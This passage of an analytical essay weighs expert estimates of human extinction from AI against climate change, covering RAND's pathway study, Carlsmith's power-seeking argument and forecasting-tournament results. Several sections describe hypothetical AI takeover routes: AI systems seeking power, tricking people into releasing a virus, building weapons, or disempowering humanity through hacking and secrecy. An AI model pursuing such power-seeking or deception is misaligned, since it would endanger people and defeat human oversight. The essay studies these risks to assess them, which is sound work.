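It also examined the three means mostly one at a time. The researchers concede that a determined attacker might combine them, for instance by firing nuclear weapons at towns that had survived an epidemic. The disease would then not need to be more than 99 percent lethal. They add that the few people left after a collapse would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so even a population large enough to recover might die out.

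### Whether AI researchers misjudge the physical steps

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works at the AI company Anthropic on making AI systems share human values, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. In a report carried by Scripps News, CNN asked specialists how this would physically happen, and several thought people in AI had not considered the question seriously.

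Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, compared making a virus to building a Lego model without instructions. The order, temperature and environment all have to be right, and one misplaced piece can ruin the result. He argued that if a good design were enough, developing drugs would be easy. He added that blueprints for chemical weapons are already on the internet, but few people build them because governments control the materials.

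Other critics made similar points about nuclear weapons. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, said that nuclear facilities have no connection to the public internet. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, had to arrive on a USB drive. Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford University, said that "precious few" people in AI know anything about nuclear weapons. Journalists can also overstate what these weapons can do. The CNN report describes them as generally understood to be able to kill all human life, but neither RAND nor Geist concluded this.

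Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that the critics have the wrong kind of system in mind. He worries that an AI system could start from almost nothing and build its own nuclear weapons, or something more advanced, not that it will take over existing ones. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios of AI development, thinks a much smarter system could trick a person into making and releasing a virus. He says scientists already ask AI systems which experiments to run.

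The reply has some force, because listing the obstacles to known methods doesn't prove that no other method exists. A general in 1900 could have given excellent reasons why no single bomb would destroy a city, but all of them would have been about the explosives he knew.

But if the system would use means that nobody has foreseen, AI researchers can't foresee them either, so virologists would lose their advantage on this step without AI researchers gaining one. Khlaaf also objects that scientific claims must be testable, and it is hard to think of a test for a method that nobody can describe.

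In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) takes a position between the two. He warns against ruling out strategies that people can't predict, but also against assuming that "better than human" means "able to do anything physically possible". Inventing a new technology can take laboratories, workers and slow experiments, however clever the inventor, and a system that has to build a factory before it can attack gives people time to notice.

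Soares and RAND also make different but compatible claims about intention, since RAND studied three weapons and Soares is describing industrial growth. In RAND's scenarios, extinction happens only when it is intended. Soares thinks an indifferent system could cause it, because a system whose only goal was to run more computers might change the planet until people could no longer live there. Such a system would not need to hunt down survivors, but it would need a mostly automated economy that could expand across the world without people, and no such economy exists yet.

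### Why disempowerment needs fewer steps

An AI system could take control without killing most people. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for awareness of such risks, makes this its main criticism of RAND in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025). Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 people, after which the 9 million inhabitants of the Netherlands surrendered. About one death per 8,000 inhabitants was enough. (The country had also just lost several days of fighting against a much larger army, so the bombing was not the only cause.)

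For permanent disempowerment, one step therefore replaces the last two in the AI chain: people try to regain control and permanently fail. Nobody has to be able to kill the last isolated community. AI researchers know about a larger share of the steps in this shorter chain, so they are better placed to answer the ESPAI question, which combines disempowerment with extinction, than a question about extinction alone.

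Carlsmith's report is a detailed attempt to estimate the probability of this shorter chain. He divides it into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The last column is an addition to his estimates.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability | Fields that know most about it |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at an affordable cost, AI systems that make plans, understand power and outperform the best humans at important tasks | 65% | Machine learning |
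| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | Economics |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive | 40% | Machine learning |
| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Machine learning, computer security |
| This ends in the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans | 40% | Political science, security studies |
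| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Philosophy |

The product is about 5 percent. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10 percent. The note gives only the new total, so it doesn't show which premises he had changed his mind about.

Neither figure is a probability of extinction. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which adapts Carlsmith's argument, also treats disempowerment and existential catastrophe as its final claims. To get a probability of extinction from Carlsmith's 5 percent, one would have to multiply it by the chance that disempowerment leads to everyone's death.

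Even for disempowerment, much depends on the fifth premise, which machine learning researchers are poorly placed to judge. If Carlsmith had given it a probability of 4 percent instead of 40, his total would have been about 0.5 percent. He lists eleven things that could decide a struggle between people and AI, among them money, secrecy, hacking, human helpers and control of automated factories. He also expects people to fight back. After a serious incident they might recall products, pass laws or agree on a worldwide ban, and he notes that societies have held back from human cloning and, after accidents, reduced their use of nuclear power. But competition could keep dangerous systems in use even after everyone knew about the problem. He compares this to climate change, which has worsened despite decades of scientific consensus.

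Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made these estimates alone, though he thanks several people for discussions, including Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI. He warns that people hesitate to give any single premise a very high probability, so a longer list of premises tends to produce a lower total. Ten premises at 90 percent each multiply to only 35 percent. As a partial check, he restated the argument with fewer premises. He also notes that his figure is a lower bound for this kind of danger, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises were false. The same cautions apply to the climate chain and to any calculation that multiplies a few round numbers.

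Disempowerment could still lead to extinction much later. The Observatory argues that an AI system with permanent control would not need to act quickly and could kill people by any means it chose. If so, the survivors' isolation would protect them far less than it does in RAND's scenarios, and the system's goals would matter more. Machine learning researchers know something about how training shapes those goals, so their knowledge would remain useful for longer on this path.

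### Who studies survival after a collapse

If a disaster caused by either climate change or AI leaves scattered survivors and no one in control, the last step in assessing extinction risk is to judge whether the survivors could feed themselves, stay healthy and have enough children.

RAND's team assumed that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. Reducing 8 billion people to 4,000 means killing 99.99995 percent of them. Where the survivors live also matters. If 800,000 people were spread over 8,000 places, with 100 in each, every group would be far below that minimum of a few thousand unless some groups found one another and joined together.

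The few researchers who work on survival come from many disciplines. In *Climate Change, Uncertainty, and Global Catastrophic Risk*, Baum (2024) refers readers to *Resilience to global food supply catastrophes*, a paper on whether people could adapt to disasters such as nuclear winter. He wrote it with the engineers David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce, the climatologist Alan Robock and the sociologist Richelle Winkler. Denkenberger and Pearce have also written a book about feeding everyone after such a disaster, partly with foods that need no sunlight, such as mushrooms grown on dead wood.

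Archaeologists and historians contribute evidence about past collapses. Beard and colleagues note that societies have often adapted to climate changes or recovered after a collapse, but give two reasons not to rely on this. First, earlier survivors had a fairly stable climate and healthy ecosystems, which people would not have after extreme warming. Second, modern societies depend on one another so closely that the failure of a few important states could spread across the world, leaving fewer places able to help.

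The field is small, so the same names recur. Kemp is an author of the 2021 study with Beard, of "Climate Endgame" and of the 2024 chapter, and several papers Baum recommends come from his own institute. Agreement among these works is therefore weaker evidence than it would be in a larger field. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes and expert views on their likelihood, describes the whole subject as deeply uncertain.

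The existing work also suits some disasters better than others. Foods that grow without sunlight would help during a nuclear winter, when it is dark and cold. They would help less on an overheated planet, where people would have plenty of sun but too little cool, wet land.

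## How the estimate changes with the panel that is asked

No discipline covers the whole path to extinction, so the estimate an outsider hears depends a good deal on which experts were asked. Nobody seems to have asked climate scientists for a probability of extinction, but two economists have surveyed climate experts about severe economic loss and received numerical answers.

### What climate experts say when asked

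William Nordhaus, who later won the Nobel Prize in economics for his work on climate change, published the smaller survey, *Expert Opinion on Climatic Change*, in 1994. He gave 19 economists, other social scientists and natural scientists several warming scenarios, including 3 °C and 6 °C by 2090. He asked how much each scenario would cost the world economy and how likely it was to cause a lasting loss of at least a quarter of world income. The natural scientists were far more pessimistic, putting the damage from extreme warming 20 to 30 times higher than mainstream economists did, partly because they counted losses that have no market price, such as damage to ecosystems.

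The exact factor means little with so few respondents. But someone who wanted to defer to "the experts" on climate damage could have got either answer, depending on which university department she asked.

Robert Pindyck of MIT repeated the exercise on a much larger scale in *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited* (2019). He surveyed people who had published on climate change, much as AI Impacts surveys AI authors, and about a thousand replied. He asked how likely various economic outcomes were, including a fall of 20 percent or more in world output, but not what would cause them. From their answers he calculated that each tonne of carbon dioxide does at least $200 of damage, or $80 to $100 excluding outliers and counting only respondents who felt confident. Climate scientists' answers again implied more damage than economists', though the gap was much smaller than in 1994.

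So climate researchers do give probabilities of very bad outcomes in surveys, despite the IPCC's habits of caution. This makes it more likely that the extinction figure is missing because nobody asked for it. But the outcomes in these surveys are much milder than extinction. If the world economy grows by 3 percent a year, losing a quarter of it would return it to its size about ten years earlier.

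Actuaries, who assess risks for insurers and pension funds, have put numbers on an outcome closer to extinction. In January 2025 the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, a British professional body, and scientists at the University of Exeter published *Planetary Solvency*. Its worst category of climate damage pairs warming of 3 °C or more by 2050 with more than 4 billion deaths. The death tolls are category boundaries in a risk matrix, a grid that sorts dangers by severity and likelihood, and were not calculated with a model of famine or disease. The temperature is also extreme, since 3 °C is at the top of the likely mid-century range even in the IPCC's highest emissions scenario. Four billion deaths would leave about half of humanity alive, so the figure is not a direct measure of extinction risk.

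### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

For AI, the best evidence on how much the estimate depends on the panel comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). It ran from June to October 2022 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*) and put the same questions to 80 experts on various threats to humanity and 89 superforecasters. Most superforecasters earn the title by finishing in the top 2 percent for accuracy in a year of a large geopolitical forecasting tournament (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*).

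Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then debated them within their own group, either experts or superforecasters, and later in teams that mixed the two. They could revise their forecasts along the way. Because the organisers couldn't reward accuracy about 2100, they rewarded accuracy on questions that would be resolved within a few years, persuasive written arguments, and correct guesses about other participants' forecasts. Rewarding those guesses gave participants a reason to learn what the other side believed.

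The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left, which is slightly broader than everyone dying. These were the medians for AI by 2100.

| Event by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 times |
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 times |

The AI experts' estimate of 3 percent is useful because it covers only extinction, whereas the ESPAI medians also include disempowerment. It suggests that at least some AI experts put the chance of extinction at several percent, which would support premise 1 of the argument from expert opinion. But only 29 AI experts answered, and they may not be typical, since they had agreed to spend months debating threats to humanity.

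Disagreement within each group was larger than the gap between the groups. Most of the AI experts' answers were spread fairly evenly between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty. Among superforecasters, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate. An outsider who defers to the superforecasters therefore still has to decide which of them to trust, or accept a median that few of them gave.

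### Whether the tournament covered climate change

The XPT's climate questions covered topics such as global temperature, the cost of hydrogen made with renewable power, and the share of electricity from solar and wind. Its published extinction medians cover AI, nuclear war, pathogens and natural hazards, with no separate figure for climate change.

Subtracting other risks from the total is not a reliable way to estimate the extinction risk from climate change. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median superforecaster gave extinction from any cause a 1 percent chance by 2100. The medians for AI and nuclear war were 0.38 and 0.074 percent, and subtracting both leaves more than half of the total. If all of that remainder were assigned to climate change, it would rank above AI.

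But the medians for individual causes don't have to add up to the median for the total. Suppose three forecasters each give a 1 percent chance to a different cause of extinction and zero to every other cause. The median for each cause is then zero, but the median for the total is 1 percent. The leftover half percent could come from this effect or from causes that nobody named. The tournament brought together the right people to compare the two hazards, but its results can't be used to rank them.

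### Four months of debate

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the gap between experts and superforecasters hardly shrank in four months of discussion. Neither side materially changed the other's views, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

They say this would be puzzling if people had sifted the evidence impartially, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already believed. That is easier to get away with when no outcome will embarrass them. In line with this, the people most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. They also overestimated how worried the other participants were.

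Misjudging colleagues' opinions counts somewhat against the experts, or at least against the most worried of them, since a person who does so may also have misjudged how widely her arguments persuade. It doesn't show that she is wrong about AI. A forecaster with a good theory of a distant danger would also give high long-range estimates and ordinary short-range ones, because her theory places the danger later. The superforecasters were as stubborn as the experts, and the same explanation could apply to them.

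In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with people who disagreed even more, recruiting 11 who were sceptical about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 who were concerned about it. By the end, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12 percent, and the median concerned participant put it at 20 percent. The organisers also asked for the chance that more than 60 percent of humans would die within a five-year period before 2100, to check that the two sides were not just using different definitions. The medians were 1 and 32 percent, so the two sides did disagree, though by a factor of about 30 rather than more than 100.

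The two groups looked for events before 2030 that would bring their views closer together. Even the best candidates would have closed only a small part of the gap. Over a thousand years, both sides saw a substantial risk of a very bad outcome from AI. Much of the dispute was therefore about speed. The sceptics thought that powerful AI would take longer to build and that societies would have time to adapt. If that is right, asking about 2100 exaggerates how differently the two sides see the technology, though it is still the right question for someone who wants to know the risk this century.

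In another follow-up, researchers interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to come up with 75 questions whose answers ought to change people's minds. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much each answer would alter their forecast of extinction from AI. On average, the questions due to resolve in 2030 were nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Answering such questions is a better way to make progress than more debate, but the answers won't be known for years.

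### Whose short-range forecasts were better

Many people consider superforecasters' lower figure more reliable because of their forecasting record. The philosopher Carissa Véliz, quoted in The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, but adds that forecasts vary so widely because "we are clueless".

By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. On those, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, but neither beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend.

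Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated how well AI systems would do on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but the experts' forecasts were closer.

| AI result | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
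| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave the four results 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did, and an outsider can use these ratios to judge how far the results should shift her trust. If the results were independent, she should multiply the ratios, which gives odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. But the results are far from independent, since the same advances in language models probably lie behind all four. If she treats them as a single surprise, the odds are only between about 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

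On climate technology, the experts were less accurate than the superforecasters. Plants that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Both groups also expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper than it turned out to be, with the experts again further off. Experts may simply expect faster change in their own fields than generalists do, which would explain why they were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

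Participants who had been more accurate in the short run did not give systematically higher or lower estimates of any of the long-run risks. So short-run accuracy gives an outsider no reason to prefer either extinction estimate, 0.38 percent or 3 percent, over the other.

### A larger and broader panel

The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, depends less on a few dozen volunteers. Murphy and colleagues describe a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, technical staff at leading AI companies, economists and policy specialists. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, about three times as long as ESPAI takes, and wrote out their reasons. They mostly agreed with superforecasters about AI's progress and its effects on society, but tended to expect somewhat faster progress.

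The institute asked this panel between 19 May and 10 June 2026 about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's people within five years. Insider.gr reports the medians.

| AI catastrophe by | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 2050 | 2% | 0.88% |
| 2100 | 5% | 2.4% |

The threshold is the same as in the XPT, so the two panels' estimates are comparable. Between 2022 and 2026, the superforecasters' estimate for 2100 barely changed, from 2.13 to 2.4 percent, while the experts' fell from 12 to 5 percent. The gap between the groups shrank from nearly sixfold to about twofold.

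The newer panel's lower estimate is more likely due to its different membership than to AI experts becoming less worried, because AI advanced faster over those four years than most of them expected. The XPT's AI experts had signed up for a tournament about existential risk, while the newer panel includes many economists and policy specialists whose work is unrelated to it. If so, some of the well-known gap between "experts" and "superforecasters" was due to which experts were asked.

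The forecasts also depend on how fast AI develops. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel to imagine two worlds in 2030. In the slow one, AI is no more than a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent in the slow world and 10 percent in the rapid one. Panelists who disagreed about AI's danger may therefore have been disagreeing about its progress, a question AI researchers know more about.

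The panel also estimated the risk of a catastrophe of this size from any cause. In the rapid world the median was 15 percent by 2100, and the typical expert attributed about two thirds of her total to AI. In the slow world AI's share was roughly 30 percent. The remainder covers climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and every other cause, so most of these experts would have to rank climate change below AI in the rapid world. In the slow world the remainder is large enough that climate change could still rank first. Panelists who gave AI a larger share argued that it is becoming involved in nearly every route to catastrophe. Those who gave it a smaller share disagreed and considered the other dangers substantial in their own right.

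Philip Tetlock, whose research made superforecasters famous, is also involved in a project that uses AI systems as forecasters. According to *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026), these systems put the chance that AI kills about a billion people at less than 0.5 percent by 2030 and less than 5 percent by 2050. For a catastrophe from any cause, they gave 8.5 percent by 2050. The upper limits for AI are compatible with the human panel's medians, but the systems learned from what people have written, including published forecasts, so the agreement adds little evidence.

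### Panels that give much higher figures

The highest figures come from people who work on existential risk. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who allowed their answers to be made public, the median was 25 percent and the mean 34 percent. The middle half of the answers ran from 14 to 50 percent. According to The Irish Times, a group of nine forecasters in 2023 gave a 30.5 percent chance of an AI catastrophe that kills most of humanity by 2200.

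The summit's 25 percent is about eight times the XPT experts' 3 percent, but the summit's question was broader because it included disempowerment and extinction from any cause, not only AI. One respondent put extinction below 10 percent and thought disempowerment much more likely. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if humans as they exist today were gone, so the respondents were not all estimating the same thing. The estimate also depends on who is invited to such a meeting, and the next section discusses why safety leaders differ from other researchers.

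*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used a different kind of panel and a much lower threshold. In this Delphi study, 272 AI experts rated 24 risks anonymously in three rounds late in 2025, and could revise their ratings after reading one another's reasons. They gave 18 of the risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophic outcome within five years if companies and governments carried on as they were. The highest average probability, 21.5 percent, was for a catastrophe caused by AI systems acquiring dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or designing weapons. Even with practical safeguards, the experts put no risk below 5 percent.

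These numbers aren't directly comparable with the other panel's 0.3 percent by 2030, though they look far more alarming. "Catastrophic" here could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or severe damage to something intangible such as democracy. An event that killed 10 percent of humanity would be about 800 times as deadly as one that killed a million people. A person could consistently give a 20 percent chance to a catastrophe in this broad sense and a 0.3 percent chance to an event that killed 10 percent of humanity.

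Adding up the 24 probabilities would also be a mistake, because the risks overlap. An AI system that helps terrorists make a virus could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Saeri and colleagues caution that the numbers summarise what the experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. They also concede that different kinds of harm may not be equally bad at the same level, so some experts may have been thinking mainly of money and others of deaths.

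### How large a discount would reverse the ranking

An outsider who suspects that AI researchers exaggerate could mark their figure down and see whether AI still comes out ahead. The XPT offers one possible discount, the eightfold gap between AI experts and superforecasters. Applied to the ESPAI median of 5 percent, it gives:

5% ÷ 8 ≈ 0.6%

That is still about six times Toby Ord's estimate of 0.1 percent for climate change. To match his figure, she would have to divide her starting AI estimate of 5 percent by 50, or divide by 100 if she started from ESPAI's more recent median of 10 percent.

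This treats the two hazards unequally by discounting only the AI estimate. If she applied the eightfold discount to both, AI would fall to about 0.6 percent and climate change to about 0.01 percent. AI would still be fifty times as high, because an equal discount doesn't change the ratio. She has some reason to leave the climate figure alone, since it already comes from a generalist and not from climate specialists. Discounting only AI also makes it harder for the AI estimate to remain the higher of the two.

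She could have chosen a gap between experts and superforecasters other than the eightfold one. The next table applies several such gaps to the same 5 percent.

| Source of the gap | Gap | What remains of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 panel, catastrophe by 2100 | 2.1 times | 2.4% |
| XPT, catastrophe by 2100 | 5.6 times | 0.9% |
| XPT, extinction by 2100 | 7.9 times | 0.6% |
| XPT, extinction by 2050 | 37 times | 0.14% |
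| XPT, extinction by 2030 | 200 times | 0.025% |

Of the five gaps, only the one for 2030 reverses the ranking. It is the least suitable because it comes from medians of 0.02 and 0.0001 percent for the next few years, while the 5 percent figure is about the long run.

A second correction brings the estimates for the two hazards much closer. If only a fifth of the AI researchers' 5 percent is for literal extinction, as in an earlier illustration, their figure is 1 percent before any discount and about 0.13 percent after the eightfold discount. That is close to Ord's 1 in 1,000 for climate change, though the comparison isn't quite fair because Ord's figure also includes outcomes that some people survive.

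She might also wonder whether the climate figure is too low. On AI, generalists gave lower numbers than specialists, and in Nordhaus's survey economists gave much lower numbers than natural scientists. If climate specialists were 20 to 30 times as pessimistic about extinction as Ord is, their figure would be 2 to 3 percent, close to what AI experts say about AI. There is no evidence that they are that pessimistic. Nordhaus asked about economic damage, and Kemp thought even 1 percent far too high. Still, the ranking depends a good deal on comparing AI specialists with a generalist on climate.

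Using generalists' estimates for both risks would be fairer. The superforecasters' 0.38 percent for AI is about four times Ord's 0.1 percent for climate change, although the two estimates still come from different people using different definitions.

These comparisons test how sensitive the ranking is to the choice of panel, but they can't establish how large either risk is. No panel gave both numbers. The 5 percent covers extinction and disempowerment with no deadline, while Ord's figure covers extinction and permanent collapse within about a century. The eightfold gap is between 29 AI experts and 88 superforecasters, and nobody knows whether superforecasters would differ from thousands of ordinary AI authors by the same factor.

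Narayanan, who advises the institute's expert panel, and Kapoor would object to the whole calculation. They repeat in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that no validated model or method supports the AI figures, and dividing one such figure by another doesn't produce a more reliable one. Readers can still use the test to check an argument, because whether a modest discount would put climate change first is a matter of arithmetic, and for these figures it would not.

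A better comparison would be easy to make, because the institute already has a panel of experts and superforecasters who answer questions every month. It could add climate scientists to the panel and ask everyone to estimate the chance that each hazard causes human extinction by 2100, using one definition of extinction and one rule for disasters with several causes.

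## Who enters each field and who answers the surveys

Panels give different estimates partly because they are made up of different people, and much of that selection happens before anyone sends out a survey. People choose a field partly because of what they already believe about it. They then work on some questions and neglect others, and many ignore the surveys they receive. Each of these selection effects could raise or lower the estimate an outsider hears.

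### Who enters and who stays

People who expect little from AI are unlikely to make a career of it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Researchers can expect AI to become very capable and still think it dangerous. High expectations can even raise their estimates of extinction risk, because only a powerful technology could end humanity.

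In an invented example, people in the field think powerful AI has an 80 percent chance of arriving this century and, if it arrives, a 6 percent chance of causing extinction. People outside the field put these chances at 30 percent and 16 percent. Multiplying the two chances gives an extinction risk of 4.8 percent for both groups. Small changes to these inputs would give either group the higher estimate, so knowing that the field is full of enthusiasts doesn't tell an outsider whether its extinction estimate is too high or too low.

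Fear of AI also affects who works on it. The non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with 12 current and former staff of leading AI laboratories, which SMARTmania summarises. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more, and said he would leave if he did not believe his work reduced the risk. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thinks AI development needs real government oversight. Some people stay in the field because of their fear and others leave, but a few interviews can't show which is more common. A student who was too worried about AI to enter the field would not appear in a survey of AI authors.

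Selection of this kind could explain most of the gap between ordinary AI researchers and the safety leaders whose median was 25 percent. In the 2024 round of ESPAI, about a quarter of answers were 25 percent or higher. If 2,500 of 10,000 researchers held such a view, and 10 percent of them moved into safety work, compared with 0.5 percent of the others, the safety field would have about 288 members. Of these, 250, or 87 percent, would give at least 25 percent, even though nobody had learned anything new or changed their mind. Safety researchers have also spent longer on the arguments than most of their colleagues, which is a reason to listen to them, but their high estimates alone don't show that studying the arguments changed their minds.

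If worried researchers were steadily leaving AI, those who stayed longest should be noticeably calmer than newcomers. Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on the probability that respondents gave to extremely bad outcomes. This counts against a strong trend in one direction, but opposite trends could cancel out if some researchers grow more worried as they learn while the most worried leave. The comparison also can't show whether people's level of worry affects who enters the field.

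People who care about the environment may be more likely to enter climate science. Two thirds of the IPCC authors who answered Nature's survey said they engaged in advocacy in their own time, and 81 percent thought other scientists should, according to Gizmodo's *The Scientists Are Terrified*. These results could also arise if people took up climate physics out of curiosity and became alarmed by what they found. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require surveying students before they chose a subject and again years later. Neither field seems to have such a study.

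If environmental concern draws people into climate science, the field's view that human extinction is very unlikely becomes more persuasive, because people who were already worried about the planet would be expected to give higher estimates. The same argument doesn't work for AI researchers, because nobody knows whether selection into their field has raised or lowered their estimates.

### Whether familiarity causes concern

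*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, about their beliefs and how well they knew eight concepts. Four concepts came from ordinary machine learning and four from AI safety, including instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as keeping themselves running.

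The respondents who were least familiar with the safety concepts were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Many respondents did not know the concepts well. For example, 63 percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name. (The study's abstract gives the share who had heard of it as 21 percent, which can't be right because the other 37 percent knew at least a little about it.) The most concerned respondents, however, were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning.

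Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 5. Average agreement that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated was 1.6 among safety researchers, 3.3 among academics and 3.6 among people in industry. Overall, 43 percent agreed that the risks are overstated and 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth of the sample agreed with both. Those answers are consistent if these respondents think the danger is real but smaller than people claim.

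Field suggests that safety advocates should start by explaining the basic concepts. That advice makes sense if learning the concepts makes people more concerned, but concern could also lead people to learn the concepts. Someone who is already worried has more reason to read about AI safety, while someone who finds the idea silly will probably never come across "instrumental convergence".

A third possibility is that the association comes largely from how Field found his respondents. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, which would attract worried people and also teach them the vocabulary. Suppose that 30 of 100 other researchers know the concepts, and that 40 percent are worried in both the familiar and unfamiliar groups. Adding ten safety researchers who are all familiar and worried raises the share of worried people among the familiar to 22 out of 40,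 or 55 percent. Those ten respondents alone create a 15-point gap between familiar and unfamiliar people.

An experiment can help settle the direction of causation. Field randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short texts. Three warned about technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. This is the right kind of test, but with fewer than 30 people per text, it could detect only large effects. Even a large effect would show only how a few pages change someone's opinion, and years of reading may have a different effect.

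A public event at Harvard University in March 2026 gives some further evidence. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued there that advanced AI threatens human survival, and he and the moderator, Greg Kestin, surveyed the audience before and after. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 9 of the 15 people who knew little about the subject beforehand raised their estimate of the risk, and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. So hearing the case can raise a newcomer's concern, at least in the short term. However, the survey had no comparison group, and some people may have felt social pressure to agree with Soares.

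### Questions that each field neglects

Even a representative panel can report only on what its field has studied. *Betting on the best case* (Jehn et al., 2021) compared how often IPCC reports mention different levels of warming with how likely those levels are, and found that warming of 3 °C or more received less attention than its likelihood would justify. *Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures* (Jehn et al., 2022) found that the emphasis had moved further towards warming of 2 °C and below.

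Luke Kemp co-wrote both studies and "Climate Endgame", so the studies don't independently support its complaint of neglect. "Climate Endgame" also offers fairly innocent explanations for the neglect. Governments set targets of 1.5 and 2 °C in the Paris Agreement and wanted to know what those targets would achieve, and assessing how disasters combine is harder than studying one effect at a time.

Burgess and colleagues seem to contradict this when they say the IPCC focuses too much on its highest emission pathway. Both claims could be true, because one is about emissions and the other is about temperature. For example, a crop study might use the highest pathway but report yields for 2050, when the world would still be well below 4 °C. The study would add to the attention given to high emissions, but scientists would learn nothing from it about a very hot planet.

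For extinction, matching research to likelihood would still leave too little work on the extremes. The next table uses invented numbers.

| Warming | Chance of this warming | Chance that it causes extinction | Share of total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3 °C | 85% | 1 in 10 million | 0.4% |
| 3 to 5 °C | 13% | 1 in 100,000 | 6% |
| Above 5 °C | 2% | 1 in 1,000 | 94% |

If scientists published papers on each level of warming in proportion to its probability, 2 percent of the papers would cover the levels that account for 94 percent of the extinction risk. This distribution may suit governments planning flood defences, but it means that a climate scientist who calls extinction very unlikely is relying mostly on research about much milder conditions.

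AI research has a similar gap, judging by what its researchers say. Grace and colleagues report that 70 percent of respondents in 2023 thought society should prioritize AI safety research more than it does, up from 49 percent in 2016. They also asked about a problem raised by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that an advanced system will do exactly what people ask for and not what they want. Just over half called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. Yet respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other AI problems, which may be why so few of them work on it.

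The climate gap is easier to close. Climate modellers can simulate 6 °C of warming with the same physics they use for 2 °C, and agronomists can test how wheat grows in that heat. AI researchers can study how current systems deceive or resist correction, but they have no tested way to extrapolate from these to systems that could overpower humanity. More research would help in both fields, though much of the uncertainty about AI would probably remain until such systems were close to existing.

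### Who answers the surveys

Only about 15 percent of the researchers AI Impacts invited took part in 2023, and about 10 percent replied in 2024. Sceptics suspect that people who worry about AI are more likely to respond, which would raise the median estimate of extinction risk.

AI Impacts has a good defence against the simplest form of this suspicion. The invitation did not mention risk, so most people could not have chosen to take part because of the extinction questions. It also offered $50, which would appeal to people whether or not they were worried. About 95 percent of those who started the 2023 survey finished it. AI Impacts calculates that the median would still be 5 percent even if the missing 5 percent were the least concerned people in the sample and the least concerned 5 percent of the rest had skipped the question. Only 73 percent finished in 2022, so this part of the defence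 is weaker for that round.

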